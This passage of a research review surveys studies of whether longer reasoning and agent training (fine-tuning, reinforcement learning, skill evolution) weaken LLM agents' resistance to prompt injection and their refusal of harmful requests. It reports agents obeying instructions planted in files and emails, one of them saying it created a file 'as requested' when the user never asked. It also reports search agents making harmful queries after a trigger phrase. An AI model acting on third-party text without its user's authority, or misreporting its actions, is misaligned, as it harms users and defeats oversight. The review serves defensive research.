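Mu and colleagues approximated extra thinking in a chat model by having Llama 3.1 8B reread its answer and edit it to follow the system prompt more closely. Scores rose on three of the five tests but fell on the rules and access code tests. They take this as a sign that models need reinforcement learning to reflect effectively. But a single round of editing is a crude substitute for a long chain of reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter model may edit poorly.

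### When the model can act while it thinks

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea with 12 open reasoning models. They held each model to a budget of reasoning tokens by forcing it to answer when it reached the budget and adding the word "Wait" when it tried to finish early. To test prompt injection, they gave the models a main task and data containing an unrelated instruction. The share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75% as the budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

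Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompt, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. This agrees with the OpenAI result, because longer thinking helped models apply a rule they already had.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend in the reasoning itself. The longer a model reasoned, the more likely its reasoning was to contain text that served the attacker. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning chains without such text fell from about 90% to below 20%. They consider this less worrying in practice for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output.

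It becomes a real danger if the model can call tools while reasoning, because a call can do harm before the model reconsiders. Wu and colleagues argue that if each token carries at least a small risk *p* of an unsafe step, the chance of at least one such step in *L* tokens is

Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is one in 10,000, for example, the chance that an unsafe step has happened is at least about 10% after 1,000 tokens and 55% after 8,000. That chance can never fall as the chain grows, but it approaches certainty only if the risk persists at every token. A model that has recognized the injection may run almost no risk afterwards.

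Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call tools directly in their reasoning by writing the call between special markers. Phi-4-reasoning made unsafe calls in none of the cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in about 13% with 8,000. Wu and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence, because the models had no built-in ability to use tools this way. The model may also have looked safe at 100 tokens because it had little room to make any tool call. The results would be more informative if they included how often the model made the calls that its task required.

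### Thinking on and off in tool-using agents

More recent work tests the same model as an agent with thinking on and off, or at different levels. The results conflict.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports results for Qwen-Flash with and without thinking in AgentDojo's four environments. Against one attack, thinking raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 30% to 49%, and in banking from 33.3% to 66.0%. Against another, it raised the average from about 66% to 76%, lowering ASR only in the Slack environment. The paper's explanation is that reasoning makes the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but not at detecting them. That is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring separately how often the model follows injected instructions and how often it completes the injected goal.

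In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.6-Terra was slightly harder to hijack at higher reasoning effort on the AgentDyn tasks, where some embedded instructions are helpful. A language model trained to write injections succeeded in 19.4% of single attempts at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, its success rate fell from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high. The rate did not fall steadily on the software tasks, where single attempts succeeded 30.6% of the time at low effort and 31.4% at high. The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might erase the difference.

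Smaller tests can give conflicting results. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) found fewer successful attacks with thinking enabled in a pilot, but more in a follow-up. Both had about a dozen trials per condition.

The results may disagree partly because Qwen-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra faced different attacks and tasks, and because *Climbing the Hill* compared levels of effort rather than comparing thinking with no thinking. The models' earlier training may also have contributed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation at run time helps most in models that are already robust, for example because their developers trained them against attacks. If GPT-5.6-Terra had more of that training than Qwen-Flash, longer thinking could help it more. Neither agent study tested this explanation.

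*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examines what happens after an agent has read an injection. Its experiments repeatedly restart agents from identical points in AgentDojo runs, with thinking on or off, using two Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without thinking, the outcome was largely settled once the agent had read the injection, but with thinking, more starting points led to different outcomes on different tries. The Qwen3 agents had four tries per starting point with thinking and eight without, which should have made mixed outcomes harder to find with thinking.

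Thinking therefore seems to give the agent more chances to change course, and how it uses them may depend on its training. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to think longer, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. Turning thinking on in Qwen-Flash raised one attack's average success rate by almost 20 points, with no change to the weights. Unless researchers give both checkpoints the same reasoning budget, longer thinking alone could explain a similar rise after reinforcement learning.

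## Does training on agent tasks weaken other safety behavior?

Refusing a harmful request and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills. To refuse to help a user with a scam, an agent has to recognize that the task is harmful, even though it should normally do what the user asks. An instruction planted in an email may call for a harmless action, so the agent has to recognize that the email's author has no authority over it.

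| Who wants the action | Harmless action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Do it | Refuse |
| A third party, without the user's authorization | Ignore it | Ignore it |

Refusal tests cover only harmful requests from the user, while injection tests cover instructions planted in the material an agent reads, harmful or not. An agent could refuse to help with any scam and still obey a planted instruction to mark a message as read. It could also resist an injection without recognizing any danger, as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agent in InjecAgent did when it quoted a request for access to a smart lock as if it were an ordinary note. Refusal and injection resistance overlap when an injection asks for something plainly harmful, because an agent that won't do such things for its user may not do them for an attacker either.

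Three studies measured how models respond to harmful requests at different points in training. In two of them, training on harmless agent tasks made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so this training can unintentionally weaken safety behavior. The studies are only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because all the harmful requests came from the user.

### Fine-tuning on harmless web and coding tasks

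Training data for agents usually consists of ordinary tasks that someone completed successfully, so it contains no requests that a model should refuse. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that already had safety training on such data, producing separate agents for web navigation and coding.

They tested each agent on ordinary and harmful tasks before and after training. The 63 harmful web tasks took place on mock websites and included buying illegal goods and posting abuse. The 2,085 harmful coding tasks included deleting system files and sending private data to a server.

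| Model | Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | Coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
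| Qwen2.5 7B | Coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

All eight agents completed more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between capability and safety, but an agent can complete more harmful tasks either because it refuses fewer of them or because it fails at fewer of those it attempts. These two effects are also hard to separate in injection tests.

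On web tasks, much of the rise in harmful completions came from the models failing less often. Before training, Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful tasks, refused 2, and neither completed nor refused the other 52. After training, it completed 36, refused 8, and neither completed nor refused 19. Its refusals went up, so the extra completions can't have come from a lower willingness to refuse. GLM shows the same pattern, but Llama's refusals fell from 20 to 5 while its completions rose from 15 to 39.

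The web agents' standing instructions included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand", which may also explain why GLM and Qwen each refused only two harmful web tasks before any fine-tuning.

The coding results are better evidence that the training weakened refusal itself, since all five models refused less often afterwards. The drop ranged from about 3 points for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen to 17 points for Gemini. The Llama figures are less certain because another table in the paper puts the fine-tuned model at 84.3% instead of 71.8% on ordinary coding tasks, and at 76.2% instead of 61.9% on harmful web tasks, without explaining the difference.

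The study also doesn't show that agent tasks in particular were responsible, because Hahm and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated harmless data. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions made models more harmful too, so further training of any kind might have had a similar effect.

### Why refusals disappeared, and a remedy

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its response begins. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on the coding tasks began with "I can't". After fine-tuning on web tasks, the model was much more likely to begin with words that start carrying out the task.

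Hahm and colleagues therefore tried putting "I can't" at the start of the fine-tuned Llama's responses. The model then refused every harmful web task, but it also refused many ordinary ones. Its success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on ordinary web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on ordinary coding tasks.

Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches automatically for a better opening. A language model such as GPT-4o proposes five openings, and the agent tries each one on a small set of ordinary and harmful tasks. Each opening's score is the success rate on the ordinary tasks plus the refusal rate on the harmful ones. The language model then uses the best openings to propose five more, and after 20 rounds PING keeps the highest-scoring one. PING is a defense and is unrelated to prompt injection, despite its name.

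On average, PING raised the refusal rate by 68.3 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 points for coding agents, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. The position of the added text mattered. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of the harmful tasks with an optimized opening, but only 14.3% when text optimized in the same way was placed at the end of the user's prompt.

The fine-tuned models still seemed to recognize harmful requests. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". When they shifted the Llama agent's activations in the direction the classifier had found, the agent's refusal rate on the harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 95.9%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have left the models' recognition of harm mostly intact but weakened the link between recognizing harm and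 refusing.

PING may not help against prompt injections. It selects response openings that make an agent refuse harmful requests from its user, and this selection doesn't favor openings that make the agent ignore harmless-looking instructions in a web page.

### Reinforcement learning with a search tool

Hahm and colleagues trained their agents by imitation, so their results don't show what a reward for finished tasks would do. Yang and colleagues used such a reward to train models to answer factual questions with a search tool. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. Most of the reward was for giving exactly the right answer, with partial credit for using the correct format and retrieving a passage that contained the answer.

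They then gave the models harmful requests, such as how to launder money. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, how safe the whole response was, and how safe each search query was. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest.

Reinforcement learning seemed to have almost no effect on refusal. When the models could search a local copy of Wikipedia, the 7B Qwen model's refusal score went from 91.8 before training to 92.5 after, and Llama's went from 96.2 to 97.1. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a safe search, such as one for the legal consequences of money laundering.

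This behavior broke down when the model was made to search before it could refuse. In some tests, the user told the model to begin its response with "I need to search for more information". In others, the researchers wrote the beginning of the response. The trained models then tended to search for what the user had literally requested, then make more specific harmful searches until they found an answer. In one version, the models made harmful searches even though the researchers had written a refusal before the start of the search.

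The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 68.6% in the safety of Qwen's search queries, matches the trained model's drop from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 with the most effective version of it. The abstract instead presents the figure as a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. Llama's largest fall, 69.6%, is also the difference between the trained model with and without the trigger.

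The 68.6% figure appears to greatly overstate the effect of training, which is the difference between the original and trained models under the same trigger. With the trigger, the original Qwen scored about 36 or 37, and the trained Qwen averaged about 33 across the five versions of the trigger, with local search. The original Llama scored between 22 and 28, and the trained one averaged about 16. These comparisons are rough because the paper doesn't specify which version of the trigger the original models were tested with. The trained scores are also for PPO, and the paper's charts show larger declines with GRPO.

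Harmful searches also occurred without the trigger. The trained 14B Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its searches, so an agent can refuse in its answer while still searching for what the user wanted. A test that checks only the final answer would miss these searches.

### The direction that shifted, and a penalty that restored it

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to a conflict between two stages of training. Instruction tuning taught the models to replace a harmful request with a safer query, while reinforcement learning rewarded queries that closely matched the question, because those tend to retrieve the answer.

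They looked for this conflict in the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers they compute at each layer. They averaged the activations at the start of harmful searches and at the start of safe ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction, a pattern of changes that separates the two kinds of search. Changing the original Qwen's activations along its direction raised the safety score of its searches from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction affects what the model searches for.

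During 200 steps of GRPO training, accuracy on ordinary questions rose, triggered searches became less safe, and activations moved toward the harmful end of the direction. By the last step, they were about 2.5 times as far toward that end as in the original model.

By the paper's definition, the direction points from safe searches to harmful ones, yet adding it made searches safer. This may be a reversed sign in the write-up, but the inconsistency makes the explanation of the mechanism harder to check.

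To prevent the shift, Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

*r* = *r*_task − λ*p*

Here *r*_task is the reward for the answer, *p* measures how far the activations at the start of a search point in the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A frozen copy of the original model computes *p*, so the model in training can't lower the penalty by changing how it represents the same text. If the activations point away from the harmful direction, *p* is zero.

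The training questions were all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, which was enough for the penalty to work. After training with the penalty, Qwen scored 39.7 for search safety under the trigger and Llama scored 24.8, slightly above the original models' 37.0 and 22.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The improvement depended on the particular direction used, since a penalty based on a random direction had no effect.

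The penalty restored the original behavior, which was already poor under the trigger. The result also agrees with Shen's experiment on call limits, in which a model stopped breaking a rule once its reward depended on following it.

Yang and colleagues compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They didn't train a matching model on the same questions by imitation, so it's unclear whether the reward caused the decline. They ran each configuration only once, although the decline appeared across 16 configurations.

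### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Developers usually combine several kinds of training, and a model can become safer at one stage and less safe at the next. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tracked these changes in twelve released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They tested the checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each final answer gave real help. The table shows the unsafe rate, which is the share of answers that gave such help. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary chat model, and the Think branch a reasoning model.

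| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest improvement in both branches, and preference training reversed part of it. Reinforcement learning then lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench in both branches. On AILuminate, the rate fell for Think but rose slightly for Instruct.

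The changes in the Instruct branch during reinforcement learning are too small to interpret. When Latif and colleagues ran one checkpoint twice with the same settings, its rates differed by 0.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 0.6 on AILuminate. The fall in the Think branch is more convincing because it was also large under SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 46.3% to 34.6%. Under that judge, the Instruct rate barely changed (24.9% and 24.1%).

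Five other checkpoints received reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the pretrained model. Training on code gave 25.7% and training on mathematics gave 35.1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much safer or much less safe, probably depending on the tasks and what they reward. The comparison with the pretrained model is imperfect because it received prompts as plain text to continue, while the others received them as chat messages.

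Latif and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to any one kind of training. The Instruct and Think branches differ in data and objectives, so reasoning training alone may not explain why Think is less safe. Comparisons between consecutive stages have the same problem. Most of this training also isn't agent training, so the study shows how much safety can vary across a training pipeline but provides little evidence about agent tasks specifically.

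In their tests of Qwen3, turning thinking on without any change to the weights raised the unsafe rate at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Longer thinking can therefore distort before-and-after tests of refusal as well as tests of injection.

### When would the result carry over to injection?

None of the three studies includes an injection test in its main results. Yang and colleagues discuss prompt injection as related work, but their trigger comes from the user or from text they put at the start of the response.

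A model that becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests may not become more susceptible to prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues found that the distilled model R1-70b was easier to attack directly than the Llama model it started from but no easier to hijack through indirect injection, though they tested few indirect cases.

The results would carry over to prompt injection if refusing harmful requests and resisting planted instructions both depended on something that agent training weakens, possibly the ability to stop before acting. Hahm and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models more likely to open with an action rather than a refusal. An agent that reads a planted instruction also has to choose whether to act on it, so a stronger general tendency to act might make it worse at both refusing requests and resisting injections.

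Attacking the same checkpoints with harmful-looking and harmless-looking injections would help test whether weaker refusal alone explains a rise in the follow rate. If it does, the rate should rise mainly for requests that a model would once have refused because of their content, such as unlocking the house for a stranger. A similar rise for harmless-looking requests, such as marking a message as read, would need another explanation, like a general tendency to act or less attention to who wrote the text.

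A small change to Yang and colleagues' experiment would bring it closer to prompt injection. They could move the instruction to search from the user's message into one of the retrieved pages, and change it to request a search the user doesn't want. If the trained model ran that search more often than the original model, reinforcement learning would have made it more likely to obey third-party text. They could also test whether moving activations along the harmful-search direction changes how often the model follows the instruction in the page. If it did, refusal and injection resistance would share at least part of a mechanism. If it didn't, the shift they measured would concern what the model is willing to search for rather than whose instructions it follows.

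## What happened to injection resistance when the same agent was tested before and after reinforcement learning?

In the most direct test so far, agents' resistance to injection fell on average after reinforcement learning. Unlike Yang and colleagues, who gave their search agents harmful requests from users, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in files, emails and chat posts. They ran the same attacks on the same agent before and after reinforcement learning, and did this with three language models. In their main results, the mean attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 7.2% to 46.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small.

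These averages hide large differences between training runs, and most runs showed little change. The training also rewarded agents differently from outcome-based reinforcement learning.

### One memo, two requests

The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads files, sends messages and takes other actions for its user. One document it reads is a technical memo about security certificates that will change next Tuesday. The memo's last line begins, "Also, please create a file named output_200.txt in the drive", and gives the text to put in the file.

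During the training phase, which Wang and colleagues call adaptation, a program plays the user. It asks the agent to read a file of this kind, report its contents and complete the task described in it. The program then checks whether the new file exists. If the agent has done everything, the program replies, "Great, you correctly completed the task described in the file. Thank you!" Otherwise, it points out what is missing and asks the agent to try again.

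In the test phase, the user asks only what the memo says. The memo's last line is now an injected instruction to create a file, and the attack succeeds if the agent creates it. The attacker has no influence on training. The test documents are new to the agent, although in the main experiments their last lines still begin with "Also, please".

The memo belongs to one of five tasks.

| Task | What the agent reads | What the last line asks for |
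|---|---|---|
| File-Create | A local text file | Create a file in a hidden folder |
| Drive-Create | A file in the user's online drive | Create another file in the drive |
| Email-Invite | An email from a colleague | Add a third colleague to a chat channel |
| Chat-Message | A chat post by a colleague | Send a message to an unrelated colleague |
| Chat-Invite | A chat post by a colleague | Add a third colleague to another channel |

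Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each combination of model and task, 15 in all, and tested each one on 40 new documents from its training task. The injected actions are ordinary office chores rather than dangerous requests, so an agent can resist them only by noticing that the user didn't ask for them.

### A score for every turn

The training used the framework from *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to improve an agent through everyday use. A judge model scores each turn based on what follows it, either a tool's output or the user's next message. A passing test or a thank-you counts in the turn's favor, and an error message or a repeated question counts against it. The judge votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority decides the score.

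In the injection study, the original version of the model being trained judged each turn, voting three times. The algorithm used the score directly as the turn's advantage, whereas GRPO compares it with the scores of other attempts at the same task. A tool call that creates the file can therefore earn +1 as soon as the tool reports success, and the agent's final reply can earn another +1 when the user says thank you.

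Each run made 64 updates to a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Each task had 48 training documents, but a run used only about 34 of them on average.

### Results in three presentation orders

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment with three predefined orders of the training documents. Their main results come from the first order, and results for the other two are in an appendix. The table shows the ASR on new documents, averaged over the five tasks.

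| Model | Before training | After, order 1 | After, order 2 | After, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% | 18.5% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |

The mean rose in all nine comparisons. Averaged over the three models, it rose by about 20 percentage points in the first order, 5.5 in the second and 4.4 in the third. Two of the nine rises were smaller than one point, or one or two attacks in 200. Wang and colleagues chose the first order before seeing any results, so there is no sign that they picked it for its large effect. However, the range in their abstract, 3.0 to 39.3 points, comes from that order alone.

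Individual runs varied even more. In the first order, ASR rose in 8 of the 15 model-task pairs, fell slightly in one and stayed the same in six. Across all three orders, the published tables show that ASR rose in 20 runs, fell in 8 and did not change in 17. It rose by more than 10 points in only 10 of the 45 runs and fell by more than 10 in one. Wang and colleagues also state that ASR rose in 12 of the 15 pairs across the three orders, but that count includes any pair in which ASR rose in at least one order.

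Neither the model nor the task predicts which runs went badly.

| Model and task | Before training | After, order 1 | After, order 2 | After, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Chat-Message | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, File-Create | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, File-Create | 21.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Drive-Create | 13.3% | 95.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
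| Inkling-Small, Drive-Create | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |

Nearly all of Qwen's 17-point average rise with the first document order comes from Chat-Message, a task on which the other two runs showed no rise. Document order itself may not explain the difference, because changing the order also changes which documents are used if a run uses only some of the 48, and the agent's actions during training are partly random. A researcher who trained only one agent could have found a very large effect or none.

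### A jump within eight updates

In a separate run, the agent became much more susceptible within eight updates. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on Drive-Create, saved a checkpoint every eight updates and tested each one on the same 40 new documents. ASR rose from 27.5% after 24 updates to 75.0% after 32. Between those two checkpoints, the agent went from resisting to obeying the injection on 19 documents and never switched the other way. Random variation would have produced switches in both directions. ASR then stayed between 82.5% and 85.0% until training ended at update 64.

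Wang and colleagues tested the checkpoints in a mixed order, so gradual drift in the test conditions is unlikely to explain the jump. None of the 40 documents appeared in training, so the agent seems to have picked up a general habit instead of learning how to handle particular files. But the same model finished at 7.5% and 15.0% on this task in two of the main runs, so the jump doesn't always happen.

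### Authorization conflation and the authorization gap

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to authorization conflation. The user authorized every embedded task during adaptation, so the agent would have received the same praise whether it learned to do any task it found in a file or only those the user asked it to do.

To see which rule an agent had learned, Wang and colleagues gave it the training documents again under both requests. They measured the authorization gap, which is the share of embedded tasks the agent carried out when asked minus the share it carried out unasked. The gap is 100 points if the agent always does these tasks when asked and never otherwise, and zero if the request makes no difference.

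Before training, GPT-OSS-120B carried out the embedded task in Drive-Create 64.7% of the time when the user asked for it and 8.8% of the time when the user didn't. After training in the first order, it carried out the task every time in both cases. Training made the agent more reliable when the user wanted the task done, but the agent no longer ignored the task when the user hadn't asked for it.

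On Chat-Message, Qwen3.8-27B sent the message every time it was asked, both before and after training. On the same posts, the rate at which it sent the message without authorization rose from 0% to 88.9%. Greater competence can't explain that rise, since the agent could already send the message before training.

A gap can also shrink because the agent stops doing the task when asked. On Email-Invite in the first order, GPT-OSS-120B's execution rate on request fell from 95.4% to 5.7%, while its ASR was 0% before and after training. The 0% after training can't count as resistance to injection, because the trained agent hardly ever added anyone to a channel, even when the user asked. It could still use its tools, and on new emails it sent the summary the user wanted 85.0% of the time.

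In the second order, the same model's rate of executing the authorized behavior fell from 95.2% to 27.6% on Email-Invite and from 60.0% to 0% on Drive-Create, where it sometimes repeated tool calls until it ran out of time or context. These two drops account for about two-thirds of the decrease in its average gap. Wang and colleagues correctly report that the average gap shrank for every model in every order, but some of that shrinkage reflects damage to the agent rather than conflation.

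### Six kinds of feedback

Wang and colleagues investigated the cause by changing the feedback, but they used a different learning method, called skill evolution. In the framework they used, MetaClaw, the model's weights never change. After each conversation, a second language model, GPT-5.2, reads excerpts and writes up to three short procedures, called skills. MetaClaw then inserts some of these into the agent's system prompt in later conversations.

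All six conditions used Qwen3.8-27B on File-Create.

| Condition | Conversations before the test | What the user praised | Injections obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | None | Nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Execution rewarded | 12 requests to do the embedded task | Doing the task | 43 of 120 (35.8%) |
| Execution discouraged | The same 12 requests | Not doing the task | 0 of 40 |
| Task-free adaptation | 12 requests to read a file with no embedded task | Reporting the contents | 0 of 40 |
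| Task-free read-only | The 12 rewarded conversations, plus 12 requests to read a file with no embedded task | Doing the task; reporting the contents | 42 of 120 (35.0%) |
| Authorization-aware | The 12 rewarded conversations, plus 12 requests to read a file that did have an embedded task | Doing the task when asked; leaving it alone when not | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |

The agent praised only for reading files obeyed no injections, so praise by itself did no harm. Adding ordinary reading requests to the rewarded conversations barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), which fell only when the added files contained a task and the user praised the agent for not doing it. Authorization conflation predicts this, since only those conversations show the agent that the user's request matters.

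However, each condition produced only one collection of skills, and collections vary widely. In the main experiment, the same model and task gave ASRs of 0%, 95.0% and 62.5% in the three presentation orders, all with praise for doing the task. Testing one collection 120 times gives a precise ASR for that collection but doesn't show what the ASR would have been with another. The 5.8% could therefore be partly due to chance, and testing several collections per condition would show whether it was.

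The text of the skills is better evidence. In 4 of the 60 collections from the main experiment, the inserted skills included a rule to check with the user before carrying out an instruction found in a document. Agents with those four collections obeyed no injections and still completed at least 94.4% of the user's tasks. None of the collections that raised ASR contained such a rule. One of them, with an ASR of 87.5%, contained the instruction for GPT-OSS-120B to "execute each instruction exactly once" when a file contained instructions. That skill did not mention the user's permission.

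Some collections had the same effect without stating any such rule. Qwen3.8-27B received six skills for Drive-Create that dealt only with the format and tone of replies, but each included an example in which the agent had created the file named in a document. The attack success rate reached 45.0%.

The controls don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. An agent with the skill above is following its system prompt, as it should, and the mistake is in the lesson GPT-5.2 wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of writing a lesson. It might still produce the same overgeneral rule, and the results for Qwen on Chat-Message suggest that it sometimes does. But Wang and colleagues did not vary the feedback under reinforcement learning. Contrasting rewards might well help there too, as they did in Shen's experiment on call limits, but nobody has shown this for embedded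 instructions in OpenClaw.

### New wordings, new actions and marked tool outputs

Two follow-up experiments included a Qwen3.8-27B agent trained with reinforcement learning on File-Create. This agent obeyed 95.0% of the standard injections.

Wang and colleagues first changed the form of the injection without training the agent further. The agent obeyed at least 80% of injections reworded as a command, a to-do item or a conditional instruction, and 95.0% when the usual line came at the top of the file. It was less likely to obey a line disguised as a system message (55.0%) or a code comment (37.5%). So its habit of obeying injections was not limited to lines that began with "Also, please" at the end of a document.

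All of these injections asked the agent to create a file, which training had rewarded. Wang and colleagues tested other actions only with skills. They gave an agent seven skills containing directions to carry out embedded instructions, then planted 27 harmful requests, such as deleting files or canceling meetings, that they had selected in an initial screening. The agent obeyed in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with 1 of 162 without the skills.

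There is no equivalent test for reinforcement learning. Every trained agent was tested only on the kind of action it had practiced, so the study can't show whether an agent rewarded for creating files would also obey an injected instruction to forward an inbox. The argument that learning to follow READMEs makes agents more likely to obey attackers' emails depends on that kind of transfer.

The second follow-up tested a common defense, marking tool outputs as data. Wang and colleagues put a marker line before and after every tool output and added a system prompt note telling the agent not to carry out requests between the markers unless the user had explicitly asked for them. The trained agent's ASR fell from 95.0% to 37.5%, or from 38 to 15 of the 40 documents. The original agent obeyed none of the injections with or without markers. With the defense in place, the trained agent still completed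 every embedded task that the user had requested.

When the trained agent resisted, it told the user that the request came from the file and asked whether to act on it. When it obeyed, it reported that it had created a new file "as requested", although the user had asked only about the contents of the existing one. The agent treated the request in the file as the user's in more than a third of cases, despite having a clear rule and clear markers.

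This agent was an extreme example. The main runs of the same model on the same task ended with ASRs of 3.3%, 0% and 30.0%, on different test documents. The experiment shows how much markers help an agent that has become very obedient to instructions in files, but training doesn't usually make an agent that obedient.

### How far the result applies to outcome-based training

The most important missing comparison is an agent trained by the same reinforcement learning on files with no embedded tasks. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the rise in unauthorized execution came from further training of any kind, or from a general push toward calling tools, since any call that worked could earn +1. The task-free control rules this out when training changes the agent's skills, but not when it changes the weights. Authorization conflation is still a good explanation of the runs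 in which unauthorized execution rose sharply while authorized execution stayed near 100%, but an agent that had become too prone to act in general might show much the same pattern.

Qwen3.8-27B might also have changed much less if training on the same easy tasks had rewarded only the outcome. The model already completed 98.5% of the embedded tasks when asked, averaged over the five tasks. If an agent succeeds that often and its attempts are independent, about 89% of groups of eight attempts will contain only successes. GRPO with a single outcome reward provides no training signal from such groups, whereas OpenClaw-RL's scores keep reinforcing an action that already succeeds every time.

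In Wang and colleagues' tasks, completing the embedded instruction was part of what the user had asked for, so the tasks also did not test the README situation, in which an agent follows an embedded instruction as a means to some other goal.

Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced turn-by-turn scores for long tasks because a single reward at the end gives most turns no signal of their own. In their tests, a tool-calling agent scored 0.25 when trained with both kinds of reward and 0.19 with outcome rewards alone. The tests measured how well agents completed tasks and adapted to users' preferences, and didn't include injections.

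The mix of tasks was also unusual, because every training conversation in the injection study rewarded the agent for obeying embedded text. A large training set also includes tasks with no embedded instructions and tasks in which following a stray instruction leads to failure. Both would probably weaken the effect, although adding ordinary reading requests did not help in the skill experiment.

On the other hand, the user in Wang and colleagues' study explicitly gave permission each time. In ordinary training, a user who wants a bug fixed may never mention the README, so an agent can earn its reward by following instructions that nobody explicitly told it to follow. It would then be even less likely to learn that permission matters, and the effect could be larger than in Wang and colleagues' study.

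Training at a larger scale could also make the agent either more or less susceptible to injection. The runs were short, with a batch size of four, and the project cost about US$1,500 in computing. By comparison, when Wang, Chen and colleagues trained terminal agents with the same framework, they used 16 tasks per update, with eight attempts at each. Small batches make updates noisier, which may be one reason the runs differed so much. With much longer training, the habit might appear in more runs, or the agent might fail often enough to learn when to ignore what it reads.

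Wang and colleagues provide good evidence that reinforcement learning on benign tasks can make a particular agent much easier to hijack, but little evidence that an outcome-based reward would do the same or that the effect occurs in the mixed training that developers use for large models.

### Other before-and-after tests

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in SEAgent, a computer-use agent that generates its own practice tasks and trains on them. The paper compared SEAgent with its starting model on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark. In most of the benchmark's risk categories, the trained agent more often intended to do something unsafe, as judged by GPT-4o. It also clicked on phishing websites, which the original agent avoided.

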